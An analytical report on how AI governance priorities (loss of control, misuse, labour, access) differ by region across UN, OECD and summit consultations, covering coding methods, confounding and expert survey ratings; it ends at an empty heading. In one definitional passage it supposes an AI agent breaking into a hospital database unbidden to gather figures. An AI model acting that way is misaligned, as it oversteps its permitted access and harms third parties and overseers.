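# How AI risk priorities differ by region in submissions to global consultations

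## The consultations and the four concerns compared

Since 2022 the United Nations (UN), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies) and the host governments of a series of AI summits have asked states, companies, researchers and campaigners what international rules on artificial intelligence should deal with first. Some respondents worry most that people will lose control of very capable AI systems, or that criminals and governments will use such systems to do harm. Others write mainly about jobs, or about countries that lack the computers, data and skills to take part. The written answers make it possible to check whether this disagreement is between rich regions and poor ones. This matters because a rule against the worst outcomes will need support from governments in several regions.

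### Who asked, and who could answer

The earliest consultation was on the Global Digital Compact, a set of principles and commitments on digital technology that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in 2021. Papers began to arrive in May 2022, and until 30 April 2023 "anyone anywhere" could also fill in an online form, according to the United Nations' *Contribute to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a guide for respondents. The form was only in English. It covered seven topics, including AI regulation, internet access and data protection, and respondents could skip the one on AI. The UN Secretariat promised to compile the answers for member states, and the two ambassadors then leading the process drew on the wider consultations in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Issues paper* (2023). States negotiated the text in 2024 and world leaders adopted it that September, according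 to the timeline on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page.

While those talks went on, Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from October 2023. The United Nations chose 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. It counted more than 250 written submissions to the body, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. According to the body's draft slides, these came from 43 countries in "all regions", so more than three quarters of UN member states had no respondent. The body drew on the submissions for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024. Two of the report's seven recommendations, an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, went into the Compact the same month.

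The OECD has put narrower questions to a narrower range of people. In 2024 its secretariat opened the *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* to gather views on the level of danger at which a company or government should have to act. At the Seoul summit that May, 27 countries and 16 AI companies had committed to setting such thresholds. Anyone could respond to the consultation, and the responses were to inform further research and advice to policymakers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports these responses together with a survey of 166 experts. Of the 379 people invited to the survey, 268 came from the OECD's own expert network. Also in 2024, the OECD tested a questionnaire for AI developers to report how they manage risk. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence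 process* lists participants from ten countries, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The OECD did not ask participants in either exercise to weigh safety against jobs or access, so the answers cannot show which of these a region puts first.

The AI summits are mainly meetings of governments. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023; Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva is to host the next in 2027. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* describes how the emphasis changed with the host, from the risks of the most advanced systems at Bletchley to investment and adoption in Paris, the voices of developing countries in New Delhi and, on early indications, safety and security again in Switzerland. A group of French institutions and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, ran a public consultation in English and French for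 the Paris summit of February 2025. Make.org, the online platform that hosted the citizens' part, announced in *AI and Democracy* that the summit's organisers would receive a summary in December 2024. Its results page, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, lists 11,661 participants and 649 proposals. More than 200 experts took part in a separate strand, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*.

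The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened the most recent call in spring 2026. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, reported it in *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. Governments, organisations and individuals could all respond. On the response form, they gave their region and stakeholder group, such as government, civil society, academia or private sector. The OECD (2026) was one of the respondents. The UN counted 1,532 separate submissions, which helped set the agenda for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

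### Resolution 79/325 and the Global Dialogue

The legal basis for that meeting is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers two new bodies. One is a 40-person scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI once a year without prescribing policy. The other is the Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments and everyone else with a stake in AI. The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven themes, which the organisers of the Geneva meeting grouped into four clusters. The right-hand column below adds to the grouping published by the United Nations, showing where respondents' concerns fit most naturally.

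| Cluster in Geneva | Themes from resolution 79/325 | Concerns that fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Labour |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps, including access to applications and high-performance computing; open-source software, open data and open models | Access |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; interoperability of governance approaches | Loss of control; misuse |
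| Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Misuse by states and companies; loss of control, where a respondent writes about oversight |

Access is the only one of the four concerns that the Assembly named in a theme. A respondent who fears loss of control has to raise it under a broad heading such as "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military AI, and the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has the same limit. A government that wrote nothing about autonomous weapons in these forums may have left them out only because they were outside the scope.

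The Dialogue ends in a summary by its two co-chairs rather than a negotiated outcome, which the United Nations' *FAQ* presents as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing. Any negotiation would come later. The second Dialogue is scheduled for New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly's president has since appointed its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Under resolution 79/325, they must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". Those understandings will go into a review of the Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Member states could then give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on a treaty, or close both bodies down.

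### What each kind of document commits its author to

A submission is a written answer to a call for inputs, filed in the name of a government, organisation or person. It puts the author's position on record but does not commit the author to act, so it is easy to ask for a lot. For example, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) calls on states to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which all countries share a duty and richer ones carry more of it. The Forum would not have to carry any of that duty itself. Governments have more reason to be careful, because other governments can quote their submissions back at them. Some governments are also covered by more than one submission. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact* include one paper from the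 European Union on behalf of its 27 members and separate ones from France, Poland, Austria and the Netherlands, so a simple tally would count those four twice.

A national statement is what a government says aloud at a meeting. In the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the co-chairs set aside time for ministers and heads of delegation to give their priorities, and allowed a state to speak for a group of countries. A statement puts a government's position on record, but it binds no one else and creates no legal duty. It also does not answer a fixed set of questions, and a minister with only a few minutes to speak may leave out something that fills two pages of the same government's submission.

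The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Geneva meeting and wrote its summary. The United Nations describes the summary as their "own observations" and "not a negotiated outcome document". It does not commit even El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes the chairs' text, which reports calls for more investment in computing power. This shows that the chairs heard such calls and thought them worth recording.

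Only a negotiated declaration commits several governments to the same text. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Schuett and colleagues, and 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration by March 2026, according to a policy brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. These commitments are political, and no court can enforce them. Negotiators also remove or soften whatever any party cannot accept, so a declaration is good evidence of what many states can accept but not of what any one of them wanted most. Submissions are better evidence of a state's own priorities, even though they take little effort to write.

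### Regional groups and the Global South

The UN sorts its member states into five regional groups: African, Asia-Pacific, Eastern European, Latin American and Caribbean, and Western European and Others, which includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The groups serve chiefly to share out seats on UN councils and committees, and were not designed to bring together countries with similar economies. The clearest example is the Asia-Pacific group, which includes Japan, India, China, Saudi Arabia and the small island states of the Pacific. An average for "Asia-Pacific" would combine a government that has been rich for decades with governments that have hardly any computing power of their own.

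"Global South" means developing countries as a group, regardless of location. The South Centre uses it for both developing and least developed nations. Some papers, including CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*, use "Global Majority" instead. In UN negotiations, many of these countries act through the G77, a bloc of 134 developing states that usually speaks jointly with China. The G77 includes India but not Japan. Chile and Colombia belong to both the G77 and the OECD. The EU's single submission covers countries from three UN regional groups, since Cyprus is in the Asia-Pacific group.

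On questions of AI diplomacy, grouping countries by whether they belong to the Global South often separates them more sharply than grouping them by region. The UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. But the Global South label also groups India, which hosted a summit, with states that have never taken part in one. Respondents other than governments are even harder to classify. The South Centre, for example, is based in Geneva but writes on behalf of developing countries.

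### The four concerns and catastrophic risk

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It comes in degrees. Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a program that works through a long task by itself) to compile a market study, and the agent breaks into a hospital's database for the figures without being told to. The breach counts as a small case of loss of control, even if the operator notices and shuts the agent down a minute later. It would be misuse if the operator had ordered the break-in, but here no person meant any harm.

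Misuse is harm that a person, company or state causes on purpose using AI. Examples include a scammer who writes thousands of convincing letters with a chatbot and a group that seeks a model's help in making a chemical weapon. A state that tracks its critics with facial recognition is also misusing AI, even if its own law allows this and it would reject the word, because it intends what happens to the people it tracks. If a police system picks out the wrong person because its developers trained it on too few dark-skinned faces, the error belongs under human rights and outside all four concerns, since nobody intended it and nobody lost the power to switch the system off.

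Labour covers the effects of AI on jobs and pay, and the conditions of the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) names data labellers among the groups missing from global discussions. Requests for training are hard to classify because they can concern either labour or access. A government that asks for money to retrain clerks whose posts are disappearing has a labour concern, but if it wants the money to train engineers who will build a model in the national language, its concern is access. Many requests for "skills" could mean either, and can be classified only from the surrounding sentences.

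Access is the ability to use AI and to obtain the computing power, data and skills to build it. A country can have the first without the second, as when most people have a free chatbot on their phones but no university can afford to train a model. In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body reported that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models. The UN calls help with skills, infrastructure and institutions "capacity-building". The Advisory Body also used the term "missed uses" for benefits that people never get because they lack trust, skills or working rules. Missed uses are mostly a matter of access and are distinct from misuse.

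Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential institutions. Loss of control can cause such harm directly, if a system that people cannot stop disables or takes over things many lives depend on. Misuse can too, for example if someone uses AI to help make a pathogen. Most cases of either, such as the agent in the hospital database or a fraudster with a cloned voice, do far less harm. A respondent who ranks misuse first may therefore not be thinking of a catastrophe.

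Labour disruption would lead to catastrophe through a longer chain of events. Unemployment would have to spread fast enough to break public finances or political order, and a respondent who fears this has to argue for each step. Lack of access does harm mostly by withholding benefits, but access also affects catastrophic risk in two opposite ways. Wider access to the most capable systems gives more people the means to misuse them, but a country without its own expertise or computing power will struggle to notice a dangerous system or respond when something goes wrong.

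## How to tell what a submission treats as a priority

Whether a respondent treats one of these four concerns as a priority depends partly on which of four measures the reader uses. The easiest to count is a mention, meaning that the concern appears somewhere in the text. Space is how much of the text the respondent gives to the concern. Rank is where the respondent places it when they have to choose, for instance by ticking a few themes on a list. An ask is a specific action that the respondent requests, such as a fund or a ban. The choice of measure matters because the four often give different results in the answers to the UN's 2026 call for inputs.

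### Mention, space, rank and ask

A submission may mention a risk only to reject it. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wants a Dialogue with "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". A keyword search would count this as a mention of catastrophic risk, though Bryson did not tick the safety theme. Yet in the same answer, Bryson puts human accountability for AI, and control of it, first among the things to secure. One reader could classify the submission as opposing the concern about loss of control, and another as supporting a modest version of it.

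The themes chosen in the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) don't match its requests. The Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, explained its choice of four themes: safety, social and economic implications, human rights, and the "interoperability" of governance approaches, which means making different countries' rules work together. Capacity-building is not among them, but when the UN asked what would make the Dialogue a success, the Alliance requested ways to finance capacity-building, mechanisms to track the funding and a roadmap for national work. Davies left human rights unticked but described it as the framework for all the other themes, and a tally would not distinguish that blank box from one left blank out of indifference.

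Respondents can also write at length about a concern but request little on it. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), whose members come from both rich and developing countries, brings up exploited labour in three answers. It asks for bans on certain uses of AI, human rights checks and money for developing countries, but its most concrete request about workers is that labour organisations take part in the discussions.

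A mention is the weakest evidence that a concern is a priority, since it shows only that the respondent thought of it. The amount of space a submission gives a concern is a better sign of interest, though it also depends on the consultation's questions. Ranking is the only measure that requires respondents to place some concerns below others. The actions they request are the best guide to what they might support in a negotiation.

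### The 2026 form

The UN asked every respondent ten open questions on substance, each with a 300-word limit, and one multiple-choice question. Respondents first described the outcomes that would make the first Dialogue a success. They then chose up to four of the seven themes in resolution 79/325, explained their choice and could add issues that the themes missed. Six of the ten open questions concerned the Dialogue itself or who takes part in such discussions, so a respondent that wrote more about visas and speaking slots than about any danger from AI did not necessarily consider those logistics more important.

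The opening question also favours modest requests. A two-day meeting with no negotiated outcome cannot stop anyone from training a dangerous model, so a respondent who fears this kind of training might reasonably ask for something else from the meeting.

Respondents to the multiple-choice question had to pick their priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so their answers combine how urgent they consider a theme with whether they can work on it. A trade union might consider engineered pandemics the most urgent danger and still tick themes on which its own staff can work. The OECD explained its selection by its "potential contribution" to the themes, which is closer to listing what it can offer than to ranking the risks that worry it most.

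None of the seven boxes names loss of control, misuse or labour, and access appears only as "AI capacity-building". Someone worried about loss of control or misuse will most naturally tick "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but so will people with other concerns. The Institute for Human Rights and Business ticked it, citing "accidents, malicious use, or loss of control" in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for US technology companies, ticked it on the grounds that people have to trust AI before they will adopt it widely. The Global South Alliance ticked it too, while urging the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and deal with harms that people already suffer. The total for that box therefore doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of loss of control.

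Labour is even harder to identify from the boxes respondents ticked. The nearest box covers the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI", so a tick there could be about jobs or about chatbots that work poorly in Swahili. The IHRB and Global South Alliance submissions both discuss labour mostly under the question about issues the themes had missed, where respondents did not rank anything. A ranking based on ticks would therefore leave labour out, however many respondents wrote about it.

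A high percentage can also mean very little. If everyone ticked four of the seven boxes at random, each theme would be chosen by about 4/7 of respondents, or 57%, and a headline that "more than half chose safety" would reflect only chance. With an average of three ticks, the baseline would be 3/7, or 43%. Small groups can also differ from the baseline by chance. Among 50 respondents who tick four boxes at random, the share for a given theme will land within 7 percentage points of 57% only about two times in three.

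Counting either of two boxes as support for a priority makes that support more likely to appear by chance. Two of the seven themes bear on access: capacity-building, and open-source software, data and models. Only 5 of the 35 ways to choose four boxes out of seven avoid both, so a respondent choosing at random ticks at least one of them 86% of the time. A reader who counted either box as a vote for access, but only one box as a vote for safety, would probably find access ahead in every region even if all respondents had answered at random.

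### Three submissions coded side by side

The table below compares submissions from CCIA, the OECD and MAP-AI on the four measures. MAP-AI is a coalition led by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a US-based group of companies, campaigners, academics and investors.

Space is the number of open answers, out of ten, that touch on the concern at least once. Giving only a theme's title does not count. CCIA's published copy shows which themes it ticked. The copies from the OECD and MAP-AI list all seven themes with no visible marks, so "probably" in the table means the choice is inferred from the themes they explained.

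| Concern | Submission | Mentioned | Space | Rank (nearest box) | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | CCIA | No | 0 | Safety: yes | None |
| Loss of control | OECD | No | 0 | Safety: probably | None |
| Loss of control | MAP-AI | No | 0 | Safety: probably | None |
| Misuse | CCIA | Yes | 1 | Safety: yes | None |
| Misuse | OECD | No | 0 | Safety: probably | None |
| Misuse | MAP-AI | Yes | 1 | Safety: probably | Incident reporting, risk assessment and audits |
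| Labour | CCIA | No | 0 | Social and economic: yes | None |
| Labour | OECD | Yes | 2 | Social and economic: probably | None |
| Labour | MAP-AI | Yes | 2 | Social and economic: probably not | None |
| Access | CCIA | Yes | 7 | Capacity-building: yes | Free flow of data across borders; fewer rules on local computing |
| Access | OECD | Yes | 6 | Capacity-building: probably not | Development aid; help with statistics |
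| Access | MAP-AI | Yes | 4 | Capacity-building: probably | Dedicated funds; technology transfer |

On this coding, all three respondents seem to have ticked the safety box, and none of them wrote about loss of control. In the access rows, CCIA, an American industry association, gives the subject more space than MAP-AI, a coalition that argues mainly on behalf of developing countries. This is because CCIA writes about access whenever it writes about companies adopting AI. It asks for restrictions on data and computing to be removed, while MAP-AI asks for money for governments and civic groups in poorer countries. If a reader counted only access for developing countries, CCIA's score would fall from seven to two.

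Two careful coders could disagree on several other cells. The OECD lists human oversight among its principles and offers its research on AI agents. One coder could count oversight as a mention of loss of control, since oversight is how people keep control, while another would want some sign that the OECD worries about people losing it. The OECD also promotes a common way to report AI incidents. Such reports would cover deliberate harm as well as accidents, so a generous coder would record an ask on misuse.

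CCIA refers to misuse only in a parenthetical list, "fraud, deception, misappropriation", in a passage against making AI companies pay for publicly available training data. CCIA says that rules should target such harms, which could count as an ask, but the passage is mainly about copyright. MAP-AI says that the Dialogue should move beyond nuclear and biological dangers, and asks for more attention to cybersecurity. If a coder only marks misuse as "mentioned", readers can't tell that MAP-AI wants less emphasis on some kinds of misuse and more on others. MAP-AI also discusses the exploitation of data labellers under the heading of safety, where a coder who went by headings would miss it.

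The usual remedy is for two people to code every submission separately and report how often they agreed. The table would still cover only four concerns, and the top priorities of MAP-AI and CCIA may lie outside them. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Written Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the MAP-AI submission primarily as a call for wider participation, and CCIA repeatedly raises the cost of conflicting national rules.

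### A regional gap with no regional cause

Even when every submission is coded correctly, comparing regions can mislead if their mixes of respondents differ. IT-Online reported that governments were the only stakeholder group in the 2026 consultation to place capacity-building first, so a region's total could easily depend on how many of its governments replied. Statisticians call this confounding. In the following invented example, 90% of governments and 50% of civil society groups choose capacity-building in every region.

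| | Governments choosing it | Civil society choosing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 66 of 100 |
| Region B | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 54 of 100 |

The 12-percentage-point gap between the totals comes entirely from the 30 extra governments in region A. Governments are equally likely to choose capacity-building in either region, and the same is true of civil society. The totals therefore don't show that region A favours capacity-building and region B does not, even though they fall on either side of the 57% that random ticking would produce.

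The simplest check is to compare regions separately for governments and for civil society. To get a single figure for each region, an analyst can weight the responses so that both regions have the same mix of respondents. If governments made up a quarter of the respondents in each, both regions would score 60%.

Confounding can also hide a real difference. Suppose that 57 of the 90 civil society groups in region B chose capacity-building, instead of 45. Both regions would then have a total of 66% and look identical, even though the share of civil society groups choosing capacity-building would be 13 points higher in region B than in region A.

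The form recorded both region and stakeholder group, so anyone with the full set of answers could make these comparisons. Small numbers would still be a problem, because Region B has only ten governments, and if one changed its answer, their figure would move by 10 percentage points.

### Who answers, and for whom

A full set of answers to the 2026 form could run to 3,000 words, which is a few days' work for a ministry with a digital policy team or a lobby group in Washington. Davies points to communities that AI already affects but that could not take part in an online or highly formal consultation. Language is another barrier. MAP-AI notes that three billion people speak none of the UN's official languages. The *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs Procedural Recommendations* (2026), signed by more than thirty organisations, asked for information in the widest possible range of languages.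 These obstacles affect the results because the people who get past them are unlikely to be typical. A small farmers' association with one English speaker may have different worries from a national digital rights group with a lawyer on its staff, and the UN is far more likely to hear from the rights group.

Participation in the consultation on the Global Digital Compact was very uneven across regions. Komaitis (2024), in *The Global Digital Compact*, examined its 178 written inputs, one of them a duplicate. No African government filed one individually, and no company from Africa or South America filed one. North American firms sent most of the private-sector inputs, and European institutions led among universities and think tanks. Of the 24 submissions from the Asia-Pacific region, 6 came from organisations located or operating in China, including the Chinese government. Komaitis found their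 message fairly consistent, so an average for the region would partly reflect that shared message.

Some African governments were represented by the G77, which filed jointly with China. Komaitis classified such groups as "global", so any count by region leaves out their views. The alternative is to credit one paper to well over a hundred governments, many of which might have written something different on their own.

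Participation in 2026 looks broader. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. However, about three quarters of the world's people live on those two continents, and the figure does not show how many countries the suggestions came from.

Submissions from coalitions are even harder to assign to a region. The OECD gave its region as "Global". MAP-AI drew on events on four continents, and its endorsers include groups from the Gambia, Nepal, Burundi, Indonesia, Ecuador and Britain. Counting it as Indian or American would be wrong, and counting it once for each endorser would make a single text look like evidence from many countries.

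Coalitions also overlap. Both leaders of MAP-AI belong to the Global Digital Rights Coalition. That coalition's passage on moving beyond AI safety matches the Global South Alliance's almost word for word, including the list of harms: exploitation in data work, a lack of decent work protections, and unequal access to education. Shared drafting is normal among campaigners and may mean that many organisations agree. But a tally that treats the two texts as independent would count the same passage twice and record one copy as the view of the Global South.

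### Silence

Komaitis found that only 25 of the 178 inputs to the Compact addressed every issue. The other respondents wrote about the subjects on which they felt they had something to say. A respondent may leave out a concern because the word limit is tight, the topic is outside the forum's scope, or other people know more about it. Bryson, for example, expected others to have better answers when asked which voices were missing from global discussions. Governments may also omit subjects that would embarrass them.

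Leaving out a topic is more informative when it falls within the scope of a question. CCIA ticked "social and economic implications" as a theme, and had 300 words to explain its choices and another 300 for anything the themes had missed. It wrote about productivity, farming, education and science, but not about lost jobs. This is decent evidence that CCIA did not want the Dialogue to spend its two days on unemployment, but no evidence that it expects AI to leave employment unaffected.

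Silence on loss of control is weaker evidence, because no box or question covered it. Silence is also different from opposition. The Global South Alliance made an argument about what should come first when it wrote that AI governance should not be "shaped primarily by hypothetical future risks". Someone who never mentions loss of control has made no such argument and might accept an agreement on it with little objection.

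Repeated omissions are stronger evidence than a single one. If governments in one region kept omitting a concern that governments elsewhere raised in reply to the same question, chance would be a poor explanation. But nobody can draw that inference about a country that sent no submission. The African governments missing from Komaitis's count may have cared about AI as much as any others but had no official free to write a submission.

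## What the UN, OECD and summit consultations found overall

The UN's 2026 call drew a far larger share of its answers from Africa and Asia than the consultation on the Global Digital Compact did, but the headline results compare types of respondent rather than regions. The most direct regional figures on the four concerns come from a smaller UN survey of 348 experts in 2024. Those figures do not fit the common view that rich countries worry about safety while poor ones want access.

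### The 2026 call for inputs

The UN received 1,532 submissions before the call closed on 30 April 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, published the main results in a press release, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only stakeholder group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. Human oversight, with transparency and accountability, also ranked high, as did the social, economic and cultural implications of AI. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after the Geneva meeting in July.

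The ITU did not report percentages for the themes, how many governments replied, or which of the other groups put something other than safety first. Respondents ticked up to four themes without ranking them, so a group's "first" theme was presumably the one that the largest number of its members ticked. This kind of ranking can make small differences look like opposed priorities. For example, the ITU could have described the results in the same words if 80% of governments had ticked capacity-building and 78% safety, while 70% of civil society groups had ticked safety and 68% capacity-building. In that case, a larger share of governments than of civil society groups would have ticked safety.

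The ITU presented the wish for the process to continue as an area of consensus. Five hundred submissions, about a third of the total, expressed this wish. This shows wide support but does not establish a consensus, since the other respondents may have agreed or may not have raised the matter.

The most specific geographic figure comes from the Global Network Initiative, which reported that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society was the largest stakeholder group. The piece, by two researchers at the Indian organisation Digital Futures Lab, does not give exact shares or rank themes for either continent. Neither the ITU's release nor the United Nations' account of the consultation ranks themes by region. The UN directs readers to its Consultations page for the inputs.

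### Capacity for the South, safety for the North?

The published figures do not support reading the split between governments and everyone else as a split between South and North, even though most governments are those of developing countries and many of the best-known AI safety organisations are in Britain and the United States.

The UN has 193 member states, so if each filed no more than one submission, governments sent at most one in eight of the 1,532. Asia and Africa together have about 108 governments and sent at least 767 submissions. On the same assumption, at least about 660 of these came from outside government, which is at least nearly half of all non-government submissions. The groups that mostly put safety first were therefore not mainly European and North American.

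Respondents in Asia and Africa could still have preferred capacity-building. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 civil society groups, half are from those two continents. Of the groups in Asia and Africa, 60% tick capacity-building and 50% tick safety, compared with 40% and 70% elsewhere. Safety then leads by 60% to 50% overall but trails by ten points in Asia and Africa. In that case, both the UN's headline and the claim that the South wants capacity would be accurate.

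The mix of governments that replied could also confound the finding that governments put capacity-building first. G77 members make up 69% of UN member states. If governments replied roughly in proportion to their numbers, the finding might mostly reflect developing countries' priorities, and rich governments might have ranked the themes as their own civil society did.

Governments' spoken statements in Geneva fit their written ranking. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compares the national statements. The scholars thought the Dialogue could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, universal access to AI together with the ability to govern it. They found much less on what forum might keep AI from becoming a threat to peace and security, which may be partly because the Dialogue covers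 only non-military AI.

Individual cases don't divide neatly between North and South either. The Global South Alliance ticked safety but not capacity-building, though it requested money for the latter. According to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), Pakistan told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI, on condition that this did not become "a new form of gatekeeping". In another speech there, South Korea, a rich country with its own AI industry, proposed a global hub to spread the benefits of AI to every country. These examples rule out a uniform split between North and South, but they are not evidence of how the two groups compare on average.

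### The Global Digital Compact inputs

The consultation on the Global Digital Compact drew only 178 inputs, and Komaitis found that disproportionately few came from the Global South. Joint submissions by several kinds of stakeholder were the largest category, followed by universities and think tanks, and then by civil society. Local civil society groups sent inputs from every region except Africa, so African views came mainly through joint submissions.

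Komaitis listed the main points respondents made under each topic but did not rank their concerns. On AI, they wanted regulation based on risk and human rights, transparency in how developers build and use AI systems, trustworthy technology, and a say for groups other than governments. None of these points is specifically about loss of control, deliberate misuse or jobs. Respondents raised access under other topics, where they asked for affordable internet connections, open-source software and open data. The two ambassadors leading the process also wrote about the 2.7 billion people without internet access, and described AI as an emerging issue. ChatGPT came out halfway through the consultation, and a shortage of computing power for training AI models was not yet a common complaint.

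The study found that respondents from Africa and South America shared the general concerns about AI governance, data protection and connectivity, but put extra emphasis on inclusion, digital skills and an end to paternalism. This supports the idea that the South gives more weight to access, though the finding rests on few submissions and concerns digital technology as a whole. Respondents from China stressed common standards, a central role for governments and technology's contribution to development. Of the 27 civil society inputs, 16 concentrated on human rights, so in this consultation too, the subject varied with the type of respondent.

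Comparing the consultations over time is risky because the respondents changed so much. Komaitis concluded that nobody wanted a new UN process, partly because 26 inputs asked the UN not to duplicate the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting it already ran. Three years later, more than 500 respondents asked for a new UN process on AI to continue. The earlier inputs came largely from a community that had spent two decades at the Forum and had reason to protect it, while the 2026 call reached many organisations with no attachment to it. People may also have changed their minds as AI advanced.

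### The Advisory Body's consultations and the Pulse Check

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI listed 47 consultation events in 2024 in an annex to its final report. By its own classification, 22 took place in Europe (not counting Eastern Europe) or North America, 6 in Asia, 3 in Latin America and 2 in Africa. It counted a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union as European. The body also held 19 expert sessions on particular subjects. Three were about peace and security and one was about the future of work, but none had loss of control in its title.

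Its survey of experts is much more useful for comparing regions. The UN technology envoy's office ran this "AI Risk Global Pulse Check" from 13 to 25 May 2024 at the request of the UN AI Advisory Body. The office invited people from its own networks and the advisory body's, then used referrals to find more from regions with few respondents. 348 people of 68 nationalities replied in a personal capacity. Half were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others group, which for this survey included the United States.

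The experts rated how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The table gives average ratings for the six harms closest to the four concerns.

| Harm (nearest concern) | Western Europe and Others (175 people) | Africa (67) | Asia-Pacific (63) | Latin America and Caribbean (30) | Eastern Europe (13) |
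|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, excluding weapons (loss of control) | 2.95 | 3.32 | 3.31 | 3.33 | 2.85 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors (misuse) | 4.00 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 4.20 | 3.85 |
| Use by states that harms individuals (misuse) | 3.80 | 4.10 | 3.57 | 4.00 | 3.46 |
| Use by companies that harms customers (misuse) | 3.54 | 3.94 | 3.77 | 3.90 | 3.38 |
| Harms to labour from adoption of AI (labour) | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.37 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
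| Inequalities from unequal control and ownership of AI (access) | 4.06 | 4.29 | 4.02 | 4.20 | 3.85 |

Western experts rated unintended autonomous actions lowest of all 14 harms, with an average of 2.95. Experts from the other four regions together put it second from last, with a higher average of 3.28. The gap was much smaller for unequal control of AI, the harm closest to access, which averaged 4.06 in the West and 4.14 elsewhere. These ratings do not fit the usual account of North and South, in which Western experts worry more about loss of control and the widest gap in the other direction is over access.

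A tendency among some groups to score every harm higher could explain some of the gap on autonomous actions, but less than half of it. Across the 14 harms, experts from outside the West gave scores that were 0.13 points higher on average. African experts had the highest average when asked about AI harms in general. This tendency cannot explain the Asia-Pacific result, because experts from that region were less worried than Western ones about AI harms in general (3.79 against 3.93) but more worried about autonomous actions.

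The gaps could also be due to chance, and the published charts have no margins of error. If individual ratings varied by about 1.2 points around the average, which would be normal on a five-point scale, chance alone could easily produce gaps of up to a quarter of a point between two groups of about 175. The gap on unequal control is well within that range. The gap on autonomous actions is larger, but with 14 harms to compare, one could stand out by chance. The figures for single regions are even less reliable. Latin American experts rated harms to labour half a point above the average for all respondents, but there were only 30 of them.

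Western and non-Western experts in the sample ranked the same four harms highest. Western experts worried most about damage to the integrity of information, followed by unequal control of AI, its use by states in armed conflict, and malicious use by non-state actors. Non-Western experts ranked use in armed conflict first and damage to information third. Ratings mostly differed less between regions than between harms. Every region, for example, rated malicious use by non-state actors at least 0.6 points above unintended autonomous actions.

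Experts who gave autonomous actions low scores may still have taken catastrophic risk seriously, because their ratings covered only the next 18 months. Someone who expected AI to escape human control in ten years, with terrible results, could have given a low rating for that period. It ended in November 2025, and experts who have since watched AI agents take on longer tasks might answer differently. "Unintended autonomous actions" also covers small failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

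The survey is decent evidence that concern about loss of control exists among experts outside the West, but weak evidence about what their foreign ministries would put first. Respondents answered for themselves, and experts drawn from the UN's own contacts may resemble one another more than their governments do. In addition, 38 of the 173 respondents with non-Western nationalities lived in Western countries.

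### The OECD and Paris consultations

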